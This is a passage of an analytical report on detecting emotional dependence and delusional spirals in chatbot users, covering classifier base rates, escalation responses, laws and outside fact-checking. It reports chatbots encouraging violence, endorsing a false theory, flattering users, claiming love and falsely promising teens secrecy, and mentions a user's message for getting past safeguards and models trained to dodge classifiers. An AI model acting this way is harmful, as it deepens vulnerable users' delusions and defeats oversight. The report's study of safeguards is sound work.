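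Monitoring the chatbot is practical because the company can directly change how the chatbot behaves. In the chat logs, chatbots encouraged violence after a third of the messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. A detector that read only the users' messages would have found the danger but missed that the chatbots were adding to it.

Microsoft's eight behaviours don't include endorsing a false theory, so the detector could have missed "The work is sound", the reply that kept Brooks going. It could also miss dependence, because someone can become dependent on a chatbot that never says anything improper.

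### Signs of dependence that the text doesn't show

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether three language models could find 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance in chats that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. At least one model did well enough on 12 of the 14. One of the best results was for exclusivity, meaning claims that only the chatbot could meet the user's needs.

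The two failures were compulsively returning to the chatbot and no longer needing to talk to other people, which are also the behaviours closest to dependence as defined earlier. The data contained only one example of the first and five of the second, so the test can't show whether a detector could detect them given more examples. Compulsive return should be easier to find in a usage log than in any message. Withdrawal from people is harder to detect, since a user who has stopped seeing friends may also stop mentioning them.

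Even the good results should be read with caution, because Nguyen and colleagues tested the detectors on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour. In the full data, only 16 of 12,726 user messages contained an exclusivity claim. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce 127 false flags, against at most 16 correct ones.

The behaviour can also occur without harm. The researchers saw at least one of the 14 behaviours in 72 of 114 conversation histories, but visible harm in only 12. The most common behaviour, treating the chatbot as a real companion, was also the hardest to identify of the 12 detectable ones. A trigger based on it would mainly flag people who enjoy their companion.

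### How rare the cases are

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 give an idea of how many users a trigger would be looking for:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (users), or suicidal thoughts (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |

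With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, still used the 0.15% estimate for emotional attachment. In a May 2026 post on recognising risk over time, OpenAI calls the relevant conversations rare but gives no new percentages.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures significantly. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.15% of healthy users would produce an estimated prevalence of 0.15% even if nobody was unusually attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't explain whether or how it corrected for such errors. Its classifiers could also miss people, which would lower the estimate. The figures are therefore rough estimates, useful for planning but not as a count of patients.

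### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false flags when the condition is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has one million weekly users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are emotionally dependent. The detector flags 90% of the dependent users (a sensitivity of 90%) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (a specificity of 99%). It would flag 1,350 dependent users and 9,985 users who are not dependent.

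The detector finds 1,350 of the 1,500 dependent users in a population of one million. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who are dependent, is 1,350 out of 11,335, or 12%. If the target were psychosis or mania, at 0.07% of users, the value would be about 6%.

Now suppose a second test checks everyone the first one flagged. It has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and its errors are independent of the first test's.

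| Stage | Dependent users | Other users | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | |
| Flagged by the first test | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Flagged by both tests | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |

This is a large improvement, with only 135 more missed cases. But independence is a very optimistic assumption. It means that a healthy user wrongly flagged by the first test is no more likely than any other healthy user to be wrongly flagged by the second. If both tests read the same text, they may both wrongly flag a novelist whose heroine adores her chatbot, for the same reason. If the second test also flagged half of the healthy users wrongly flagged by the first, the positive predictive value would be only 20%.

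Real two-stage systems probably fall somewhere in between. In the example, the second test multiplies the ratio of true to false flags by 18. When Akpinar and colleagues checked flags from Replika conversations, 38% of those from the first-stage classifier alone were right, compared with 76% of those from the two-stage system. This is roughly a fivefold improvement in the ratio, though it rests on a sample of only 100 flags. The same improvement would raise the 12% in the example to about 40%.

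Adding more models of the same kind may not improve detection much. Nguyen and colleagues combined three language models by majority vote, but the result didn't consistently beat the best single model and still missed the same two behaviours. A second test is more independent if it uses different evidence, such as usage times, the user's answer to a question or a trained person's judgement.

Another way to reduce false flags is to test only a group in which dependence is more common. Phang and colleagues found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations, and that very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence. Suppose half of the 1,500 dependent users are among the heaviest tenth of users. Running the first test on only that tenth would find 675 of those 750 and produce 993 false flags, a positive predictive value of 40%. The other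 750 dependent users would never be tested. A service could also test everyone and use a lower threshold for heavier users.

If the first test were run every week and its errors fell on random users each time, it would wrongly flag about 41% of healthy users at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as those who write romantic fiction. Most users would then avoid false flags, but a minority would be treated unfairly every week.

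At ChatGPT's scale, the two independent tests would still wrongly flag about 400,000 people a week. That might be acceptable if a flag only made the chatbot less flattering, but it would be disastrous if each flag led to a phone call to the user's family. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require more evidence, and that automatic detection alone should never justify a drastic response.

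### Fiction, grief, religion and code

Any detector that reads text can mistake fiction for sincere statements. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of 155 conversation histories by hand because they consisted only of role-played stories, but a company can't manually review the histories of millions of users. When Akpinar and colleagues used only a language model to check Replika chats, it flagged 26.7% of the replies for claiming a physical body, and most of those flags involved stage directions such as "takes your hand".

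Exempting fiction would be simple but dangerous. One of the 19 users in the chat-log study was writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character after the chatbot wrote love letters in the character's voice. Another had the chatbot play a prophet and eventually identified it with a mystical being from their own texts. A better detector would look for the point at which a user starts treating the story as real, for example by making plans to marry a character or asking whether she is safe on the company's servers. Asking the user whether something is a story could also help, although someone who can no longer tell may sincerely give the wrong answer.

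Grief can resemble both dependence and delusion. A widower may write to his wife every evening and ask a chatbot to answer as she would have. His late-night messages would express love and loneliness, but he may know that she is dead. The 26-year-old woman described earlier, who came to believe that she was communicating with a dead relative, might have written some of the same sentences. A classifier that scores one message at a time will often have too little information to tell whether the user believes that the dead person is really replying.

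Religious belief is harder to judge, because "highly implausible relative to shared reality" depends on whose reality the designer means. Psychiatrists usually consider whether a belief is ordinary in the patient's own community, which a chatbot company often doesn't know. Someone who says that God answered a prayer shouldn't set off a trigger. One of the 19 users tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet, but many healthy people have founded churches. Sudden change, lost sleep and a mission supplied by the chatbot would be better evidence than the content of the belief. Even in Mehta and colleagues' study, which excluded figurative and joking statements, human raters agreed only moderately on which messages were delusional.

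Long coding sessions create the opposite problem, because their length looks worrying even though the text does not. Requiring a second sign from the text would avoid flagging most programmers, but might still have flagged Brooks because of what ChatGPT kept telling him about himself.

Most research on detection has used English. Phang and colleagues analysed only English conversations, and the chat-log study excluded logs in other languages. A company that uses these classifiers worldwide would not know how accurate they are for many of its users.

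### Users who hide the signs

People change what they write once they know about a detector. If "you're the only one I can talk to" brings up a helpline number, some users will learn not to say it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* notes that people can use many euphemisms for suicide, which automatic labels may miss. One participant in the study asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another.

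Hours of use and the chatbot's replies are harder for a user to disguise than the user's own statements. A user can avoid the word "love", but a chatbot that returns the affection may still use it. Long-running patterns also remain detectable when the user stops using a particular phrase. None of these signals help if the user moves to another app, which is a reason to keep the first response to a flag mild enough that people don't feel caught.

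Companies could also hide the signs by training a model to avoid the phrases that a classifier detects. The flags may then disappear while the model goes on agreeing with everything in different words. Someone should therefore test the classifier regularly on new conversations that people have labelled.

### Privacy

Detection means analysing some of the most intimate things people write. In the chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied, users discussed infidelity, sexuality, money and self-hatred, and described partners and parents who had never agreed to be included in any dataset.

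A chatbot has to process every message to reply, but detection also creates a record that a particular person may be dependent or delusional. That record could leak, a court could demand it, or the company could use it to sell things. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could turn signs of attachment into lasting profiles and use them to increase engagement. A list of the most attached users would be valuable to companies whose products this safeguard is meant to restrain.

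People may also be less willing to confide. One user in Nguyen and colleagues' study told a chatbot that she was beginning to hate herself and couldn't afford a therapist. She might not have told anyone if she had expected a system to grade her message.

Some designs reduce the loss of privacy. Phang and colleagues stored only the category labels, not the conversations, though they still linked the labels to user accounts. OpenAI keeps the safety summaries described earlier for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. The summaries currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they wouldn't carry a warning about dependence or a delusion into the next chat.

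Akpinar and colleagues go furthest to protect privacy by reading only the chatbot's side of the conversation. This can still reveal what users have confided, because a chatbot's replies often repeat it. In the 19 users' logs, more than a third of chatbot messages were labelled as summarising the user's own words, though raters confirmed only three of nine such labels. Akpinar and colleagues also recommend encrypting the results, deleting them once they are no longer needed and testing the detector without routinely reading real users' chats.

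Akpinar and colleagues also warn against using their flags to judge specific users or conversations, which is what an escalation trigger does. A trigger is easier to defend when it changes the chatbot's behavior, for example by making it stop claiming to be in love, because this requires no lasting record and no judgment about the user's state of mind. If a trigger does require a record, the company could let users see and dispute the record, delete it after a short, fixed period, and keep it from the advertising and growth teams.

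## Responding when a trigger fires

The first detector in the example above finds 1,350 dependent users a week and wrongly flags 9,985 others, or 7.4 for every real case. If a product responds to every flag the same way, the response does more good than harm only if it helps a dependent user more than 7.4 times as much as it hurts a healthy one. Making the chatbot slightly less flattering probably meets this condition, but phoning the user's family almost certainly doesn't. After a second, independent test, there are only 0.4 false alarms per real case, which can justify a stronger response.

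An escalation ladder therefore starts with changes the user may barely notice and ends with contacting the police. Nobody seems to have tested where the thresholds should be, so the second column of this table is a judgement based on how harmful a mistake would be.

| Response | Evidence needed | Cost of a false alarm | Who has tried it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the style of the replies | One automatic flag | A cooler or duller answer | Researchers, in simulations |
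| Route the message to a more careful model | One automatic flag | Annoyance, sometimes a worse answer | OpenAI, from September 2025 |
| Start a fresh context | A run of flagged replies, or flags on several days | Lost work, or a companion that has forgotten the user | Microsoft's Bing, but for everyone and not after a trigger |
| Offer a helpline or a person | Any clear mention of suicide; for dependence, flags on several days | Irritation, or the feeling of being treated as ill | OpenAI, among others |
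| Send the chat to a human reviewer | Two signs of different kinds | A stranger reads a private conversation | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Notify a parent or trusted contact | A reviewer's view that the user is in serious danger | Lost trust, a family row or, in some homes, violence | OpenAI |
| Call emergency services | A reviewer's view that the danger is credible and imminent | Arrest, injury or death | Anthropic, which called the police |

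A product doesn't have to start with the first response. It should show a helpline at once to someone who mentions suicide, while someone with signs of dependence might need only the first two responses for months.

### Changing the replies

The main evidence for the mildest response comes from the simulations in *AI Psychosis*, the March 2026 study whose classifier the previous section described. The researchers chose 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations. They matched them with people who had similar posting habits and language but took no part in mental health forums.

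A small language model, GPT-5-nano, read five of a person's old posts and then imitated that person in a chat, writing one to three sentences at a time. The imitations were fairly good, with word use that correlated at 0.75 to 0.80 with the real person's posts, compared with 0.61 to 0.70 with a random stranger's. The simulated users talked with three chatbots for 34 turns, and the classifier scored the language of each turn from 0 (not delusional) to 1. The table gives the average change in score per turn.

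| Chatbot | Users from delusion forums, ordinary replies | Other users, ordinary replies | Users from delusion forums, adjusted replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.013 | −0.019 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.012 | −0.017 |

To adjust the replies, the researchers only added the score of the user's latest message to the chatbot's instructions and told it to respond accordingly, without explaining what to do about a high score. In one example, a simulated user thought that a website's moderators were targeting them. In its ordinary reply, the chatbot asked what other patterns suggested that the moderators were watching. In the adjusted reply, it said it couldn't know the moderators' intentions and offered to describe how moderation usually works or to help find support.

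The direction of these changes is easier to trust than their size. With GPT-5, the average score over the whole conversation was 0.75, so a steady rise of 0.021 per turn would end above 1, which is impossible, and the rise must have levelled off. The study also gives separate slopes for eleven themes, such as surveillance and astrology, and all of them are below 0.021 for GPT-5.

Simulated users also have no beliefs to give up. A language model imitates the text it is given, so the simulated user may have become calmer only because the chatbot did. It can't lose sleep, stop taking medication, get angry and switch to another app, or come back the next morning with the same theory. And because the same score steered the replies and measured the result, a chatbot could score well just by changing the vocabulary of the conversation. The researchers describe the simulations as stress tests and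 make no clinical claims.

A more important gap for designers is that the researchers didn't test a chatbot with a fixed instruction to be careful with everyone, so their results can't show whether tracking the user's state adds anything. If general caution worked as well, a product wouldn't need a detector for this response.

Even weak evidence is enough to justify changing the chatbot's replies, because changing them by mistake does little harm. The chatbot can stop praising the user, stop claiming to have feelings and ask what would count against the user's theory. It should make these changes gradually with someone who is attached to it, since a sudden change could feel like a rejection.

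### Switching models and clearing the context

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI was testing the system by the end of the month. According to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025), the router assesses each message separately, any switch between models is temporary, and ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask.

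OpenAI's routing made many users furious. The company had first presented it as a response to acute distress, but The Decoder reported that the router also switched models, without notifying users, when they wrote about emotional or personal matters. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* describes complaints from paying subscribers that they couldn't turn the system off or easily tell when it was active. One objected to "silent overrides, secret safety routers".

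Users had reason to object to being switched to another model without notice. Someone who chose GPT-4o for its warmth and then wrote about a dead parent might get an answer in a different voice, with no explanation. With a small label naming the model that replied, the switch would no longer be secret, but users would also learn that something they wrote had triggered it, and some would start avoiding the subject. Labeling still seems better than letting people discover the switch themselves and stop trusting the product.

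Turley's statement included no figures on whether the switched replies helped anyone. It is unclear whether the router still works as it did in 2025. OpenAI's May 2026 list of safeguards for sensitive conversations includes helplines, break suggestions and refusals, but not routing.

If routing passes the whole conversation to a new model, that model also reads two weeks of praise for the user's theory. Clearing the context removes that praise. Adler suggests nudging people towards a new chat, which has the same effect but leaves the choice to the user.

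A product could make the change less annoying by carrying over a summary of the user's work. A separate model should write the summary, because the model that has been praising Brooks might describe Chronoarithmics as a real discovery. The summary should record the theory as something the user believes.

### Offering a person

Showing a helpline number is easy, but a product can fail to do even that. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports tests of a special mode that OpenAI launched for teenagers in August 2026. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to give more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that psychiatrists had decided in advance were necessary.

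A suicide line is usually the wrong resource for someone with a dependence on a chatbot or a delusion. A lonely man who talks to a companion chatbot every evening isn't in danger of suicide, and someone who thinks he has broken the world's encryption doesn't think he needs help. They may find it easier to accept support from people who have been through the same thing. Michigan Public (2026) carries an NPR report on a support group, which includes Brooks, for people who have had unhealthy attachments to chatbots or breaks with reality. A product could link to a group like this, but a volunteer group couldn't handle referrals from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

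The wording of the offer matters because most people who see it will be healthy. A novelist or a widower may resent a message that implies mental illness, and someone who is paranoid may take it as proof that the company is watching. Describing the conversation instead of the user's mind would be less insulting. For example, the message could mention that the chat has lasted five hours and that the chatbot has agreed with nearly everything the user said, then offer the user a chance to hear from someone else.

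### What happened when Brooks complained

Brooks reported the problem himself, so OpenAI didn't need a detector to find him. He wrote to its support team repeatedly, describing the psychological harm in detail and including excerpts from the conversation. Support sent the generic replies mentioned earlier and, according to Nolan, didn't pass the case to the company's Trust & Safety team. Futurism reports that support also advised him on how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

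This failure would have been easy to avoid. Only 12% of the first detector's flags are right, but a complaint from someone reporting harm from a chatbot is much more likely to be a real case. Such complaints should go straight to trained reviewers, ahead of anything a classifier finds. They will often come late, as Brooks's did when he complained only after he understood what had happened, but they can help the company find other users in the same state.

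Laws are beginning to cover complaints. According to Latham & Watkins, China's Measures require providers to set out how they process complaints and how soon they reply. SB 1119 requires operators to provide a way for third parties, such as a teacher or an aunt, to report a child safety incident directly to them. It doesn't require operators to answer these reports, let alone within a set time.

### How many reviewers it takes

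If people spent ten minutes reviewing each of the first detector's 11,335 weekly flags, the work would take 1,889 hours a week. At 40 hours each, that would require about 47 full-time reviewers for each million weekly users, and 42 of them would be reading the chats of people who aren't dependent. In the two cases worked out earlier, a second screening stage reduces the number of reviewers to 26 or 7.

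| What people review | Flags per week | Full-time reviewers per million users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything the first test flags | 11,335 | 47 |
| Flags from both tests, if the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | About 6,200 | 26 |
| Flags from both tests, if their errors are independent | 1,714 | 7 |

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. A service of that size would need about 47,000 reviewers based on the first row of the table and about 7,000 based on the last.

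Quick reviews take more staff than you would expect from these averages. The 1,714 flags come to about ten an hour. Two reviewers on duty could handle twelve an hour, and keeping two on duty around the clock takes 8.4 full-time staff. But if the flags arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 26 minutes, and about one flag in six would wait longer than 50 minutes. Since a review takes ten minutes, those flags would miss a one-hour target. Keeping a third reviewer on duty raises the staff to 12.6 and cuts the average wait to under three minutes.

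Ten minutes is also too short to read a long conversation. Reading the whole Brooks conversation at 240 words a minute would take about 76 hours. A reviewer would have to rely on excerpts and might miss important context, such as a message forty pages earlier in which the user explained that it was all a screenplay.

Companies will therefore have to reserve human review for the most serious cases. OpenAI says a small team reviews possible self-harm by adult users. In October 2025, it estimated that about 1.2 million people a week showed possible signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending ten minutes on each person would take 5,000 full-time reviewers, so a small team can see only a small fraction of those conversations.

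### Telling a friend or a parent

The small team works on Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to roll out to adults on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If the automatic system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. It also encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests ways to start the conversation.
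3. Trained reviewers look at the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and suggests checking in. It contains no quotations from the chat.

This is a good design because the user agrees to it while well, chooses the person and hears about the alert first. But many of the people who need it most won't sign up. It also covers only self-harm, so a user who stops sleeping and starts writing to security agencies would not trigger an alert. A company could let people choose other signs in advance. Someone with bipolar disorder might want a sister to know about three sleepless nights in a row. The choice of person matters too, since Brooks's closest friend was caught up in the theory himself.

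Teenagers don't choose who is alerted. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, alert a parent who has linked an account. The alerts initially covered suicide, self-harm and violence, and OpenAI added eating disorders in August 2026. In July of that year, it announced that it would tell linked parents when it bans a teenager for breaking its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, Engadget).

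The Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether parents would receive the alerts. Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and posed as four invented teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted between five minutes and an hour and all included explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert. In tests lasting several weeks, an account with 990 prompts produced two alerts before the teen mode launched, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure. Another account produced two alerts from 450 prompts after the launch, both within an hour.

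The institute concludes that the alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI disputes the findings. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), the company says that checking a parent's identity can delay the link by several hours, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour after that. The institute replies that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours.

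Two alerts from 450 prompts is less damning than the headlines suggest, because no parent would want hundreds of messages about one child. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying, even if the linking delay explains part of it, because a teenager's first disclosure may be the most important one. The institute has tested teen mental health apps that phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a disclosure.

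An alert can also do harm. One of the invented teenagers, a 14-year-old, wrote that contacting her abusive father would put her life in danger. The testers counted the missing alert as a failure, but it may have been the right result for her. A classifier that detects only signs of suicide would send the alert anyway. A reviewer who read her messages could offer her a helpline instead.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says ChatGPT told testers it wouldn't tell anybody about their conversations. A chatbot should never promise this if the product may alert a parent. A teenager who later learns the promise was false probably won't confide in the chatbot again, and may not confide in the parent either.

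### Calling the police

In October 2026, Florida deputies arrested a woman at home after Anthropic reported a conversation with Claude in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office (Constantin, 2026, *'You are never truly anonymous'*, The Next Web). Anthropic's software had flagged the chat, and an employee had read it and judged the threat credible. The woman faces a felony charge for making a written threat. According to the sheriff, she admitted using Claude like a "diary".

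Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, compares this with a case in which reviewers saw the danger and an attack still followed. Months before the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI's system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations for human review, and staff knew about them. After a case like that, a company will be inclined to report more people, even though most people who write down violent thoughts never act on them.

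Calling the police on someone in a delusional state is dangerous even when the caller knows them. Nolan describes the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, who came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. Taylor's father called the police after an altercation, hoping for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead. A company would know far less about a user than a father knows about his son, so it should call the police only when there is a credible and imminent threat to life, and ask for a mental health crisis team where there is one.

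Reporting users to the police can also deter other people from confiding in a chatbot. Someone with a violent or suicidal thought they don't intend to act on may read about an arrest and keep such thoughts to themselves, and the chatbot then can't show them a helpline. Nobody seems to have measured how many people stay silent for this reason, so a company that counts only the emergencies it caught will overestimate the benefit of reporting. The company can limit the harm by publishing exactly what leads to human review and to a report, and how often each happens.

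### What the law requires

Laws in the United States and China now require some of these responses, but for different signs.

| Law | What sets off the duty | What the company must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, all ages | The user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service |
| California's SB 1119, under-18s, from July 2027 | The operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm | Notify a linked parent, or give the child direct access to a helpline |
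| Oregon, from 2027 | The user keeps expressing such thoughts after receiving crisis resources | Intervene further, following clinical best practice |
| Colorado and Georgia, from 2027 | Repeated or severe signs of crisis | Follow an escalation procedure |
| China, since July 2026 | Extreme emotions | Generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
| China, since July 2026 | A threat to life or of a major financial loss | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
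| China, since July 2026 | Signs of excessive dependence | Remind the user that the content comes from an AI, in addition to the two-hour time reminders |

SB 1119, as GovBuddy reproduces it, requires an operator to respond to an imminent threat by connecting the child to a helpline, alerting a parent, or both. An operator can therefore use the helpline every time and never alert a parent. If it does alert a parent, it must tell the child, and it may not alert a parent where doing so risks serious harm to the child. When an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent "if practicable". This clause doesn't repeat the exception for serious harm, so an operator with a survivor like the 14-year-old above would need legal advice quickly.

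The phrase "if the operator determines" is another weak point. The duty begins only once the operator reaches that conclusion, so a company with a poor detector or too few reviewers will have fewer duties than a careful one.

Oregon's law addresses a real failure, in which a chatbot repeatedly shows the same helpline number to someone who isn't going to call it. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compare it with the other state companion bot laws passed by September 2026. All twelve require companies to detect thoughts of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help. Several add severe emotional crises, violence or eating disorders.

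Dependence that grows over months usually doesn't trigger these crisis duties. Most of the states require measures against emotional manipulation of minors, and SB 1119 bars chatbots from excessively flattering children or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. These rules govern how the chatbot behaves with every child, but they don't require the company to notice that a particular child has stopped seeing friends. Adults mostly get even less protection.

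China requires providers to respond to dependence, but reminders are enough. Providers must show dependent users pop-ups saying that the content comes from an AI, and the two-hour time reminders described earlier also apply to these users. Providers have a much stronger duty to contact someone in an emergency. They have to collect a guardian's or emergency contact's details in the service agreement, so they can reach someone even if an adult user never opted in to anything like Trusted Contact. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

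Legislators could require chatbot products to respond to signs of dependence without requiring them to contact a parent, the police or anyone else. After flags on several separate days, the product would have to tone down its flattery and declarations of love, offer a fresh chat and suggest a person to talk to. A wrongly flagged user would lose very little.

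## Checking claims against outside sources

A calmer chatbot and a fresh context can slow a delusional spiral, but neither establishes whether the user's theory is true. Brooks kept asking ChatGPT itself whether his was. An outside check would put that question to another source, even if the user didn't think to do so.

### How a check would run

On 15 May 2025, nine days after his first question about pi, Brooks sent the NSA, the Canadian police and other institutions packages of documents about his discovery, according to Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, a profile in Toronto Life. ChatGPT had prepared the packages, so the product had a chance to run a check before Brooks had anything to send. It could have worked like this:

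1. The product picks out a consequential claim, one that the user is about to act on and that would do damage if it were wrong. Here it is the claim that Brooks can break modern encryption.
2. It restates the claim without the conversation's framing. "We've cracked modern cryptography, so whom should we warn?" becomes "Can this program read a message encrypted with a current standard?"
3. It sends the restated claim to a source with no stake in the chat and no access to it or to the user's stored memories.
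4. The source gathers evidence on both sides, including anything that ought to exist if the claim were true, such as a decrypted message.
5. The product shows the result beside the draft, with links to the evidence and a note of what the source couldn't check.

Designers could easily neglect the first step of fact-checking, which is choosing the claim to check. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models and found that accuracy at judging a given claim differed markedly from competence at the whole job, which includes finding the claim and the evidence. A chatbot that has come to share a user's false belief that they have broken encryption might check a harmless fact about prime numbers and skip the claim about encryption. A separate program should choose the claims, and the user's plans are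 a good cue. Claims that lead a user to plan on writing to the authorities, spending savings or stopping medication all deserve a check. Plans also help distinguish belief from fiction, since a novelist whose hero breaks the world's encryption rarely asks for help with a letter to the NSA.

### Gemini's two answers

A second chatbot seems to have helped at the end of the Brooks case, but Milton reports that Brooks had consulted Gemini earlier and that its first answer made things worse. Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, Brooks would be a modern-day Einstein with a mind "almost unprecedented in human history", and ChatGPT agreed.

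On 24 May, Brooks tried again. He had realised that his earlier prompts were leading, so he opened a new chat with Gemini and asked how likely it was that a hypothetical mathematical framework was wrong if it had let ChatGPT solve a hard packing problem with historic efficiency. Gemini put the chance that the framework was right at "approaching 0%" and added that the AI was more likely to be mirroring its user's excitement. ChatGPT defended the theory at first, and conceded only after Brooks had spent half an hour relaying messages between the two chatbots.

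Both answers came from Gemini, so switching to another company's chatbot can't explain why the second was right. The new chat, the neutral wording and the invitation to find a mistake probably all helped, but two answers aren't enough to show how much each contributed. Gemini could also have gone wrong with the wrong context. If Anyone Builds It's *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), an online companion to a book on AI risk, notes that New York Times journalists tested whether the second chatbot could slip into the delusion too, and it did.

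The anecdote shows that an outside answer can help end a spiral, but not how often this happens, because a user whose second chatbot agreed with the first would have had no recovery to tell reporters about. Brooks was also more willing to listen than most, after dozens of researchers had ignored what he thought was a message from aliens. Gemini judged how plausible his story was without examining any mathematics, and a program that answered "approaching 0%" to every amateur with a revolutionary theory would have been just as useful in this case.

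### How much a fresh context helps

Experiments can isolate the effects of some of the things that changed between Brooks's two attempts, including the wording. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions, adding a wrong answer in 21 different wordings. "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" reduced accuracy the most, by 29 percentage points to 28%. The next most damaging wording, which credited the wrong answer to an expert, reduced it by 16 points. Of the outside sources credited with the wrong answer, another AI swayed the models least. Someone who has worked with a chatbot for days will naturally write "we", so a checker should never see the claim in the user's own words.

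Turning a statement into a question also helps. *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), found that this reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* puts the reduction at 24%, in tests with 440 variations of the prompts. The step is worthwhile because it takes little effort, though most of the sycophancy remained.

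Conversation history can also make a chatbot more likely to take the user's side. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for advice on other people's personal dilemmas with and without each student's history. They measured how often the advice sided with the person asking. A profile of the student, like those that memory features store, raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Even an artificial conversation unrelated to the student made two of the models more agreeable. For some models, a new chat with memory switched on is therefore a poor outside check.

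Those tests concerned advice, where nobody can mark an answer as simply wrong. In medicine, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that when users offered no evidence, sycophancy occurred in 1.99% of single-turn exchanges and 8.69% of longer ones. Fake sources raised the single-turn rate to as much as 3.08%, but lowered the rate in longer exchanges. A fresh context was still safer than a longer exchange, but a product should confirm that any references exist before passing them to the checker, because the first chatbot may have invented some of them over two weeks of conversation.

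Hiding the checker's answer from the user doesn't seem to help. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, along with a user's belief in a wrong answer. The models gave the user's wrong answer about as often when only a private grader would see the reply as when the user would see it. The claim itself swayed them, and claims credited to apparently reliable sources swayed them more than the user's did.

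Shapira and colleagues also found that choosing a checker by how well it resists users can be misleading. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted suggestions from sources described as trustworthy only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, and half of the suggestions in this test were correct. A checker that rejects most suggestions would have been right about Brooks, but it would also reject a real discovery. A company should therefore test its checker on surprising claims that are true as well as on false ones.

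### Choosing a checker

The costs and delays below are rough estimates for a single claim.

| Checker | Independence from the chat | Cost | Delay | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model, fresh context | Hasn't read the chat, but has the same training | Cents | Seconds | Repeats a mistake it learned in training |
| Another company's model | Different training on much of the same text | Cents | Seconds | Follows a leading question, or shares the first model's mistake |
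| Web search with citations | Depends on who wrote the pages | Cents | Seconds to minutes | Cites a page that is wrong or doesn't support the claim |
| Proof checker or code test | Nearly complete | Little to run, sometimes a lot to prepare | Minutes once the proof or test is ready | Confirms something other than what the user meant |
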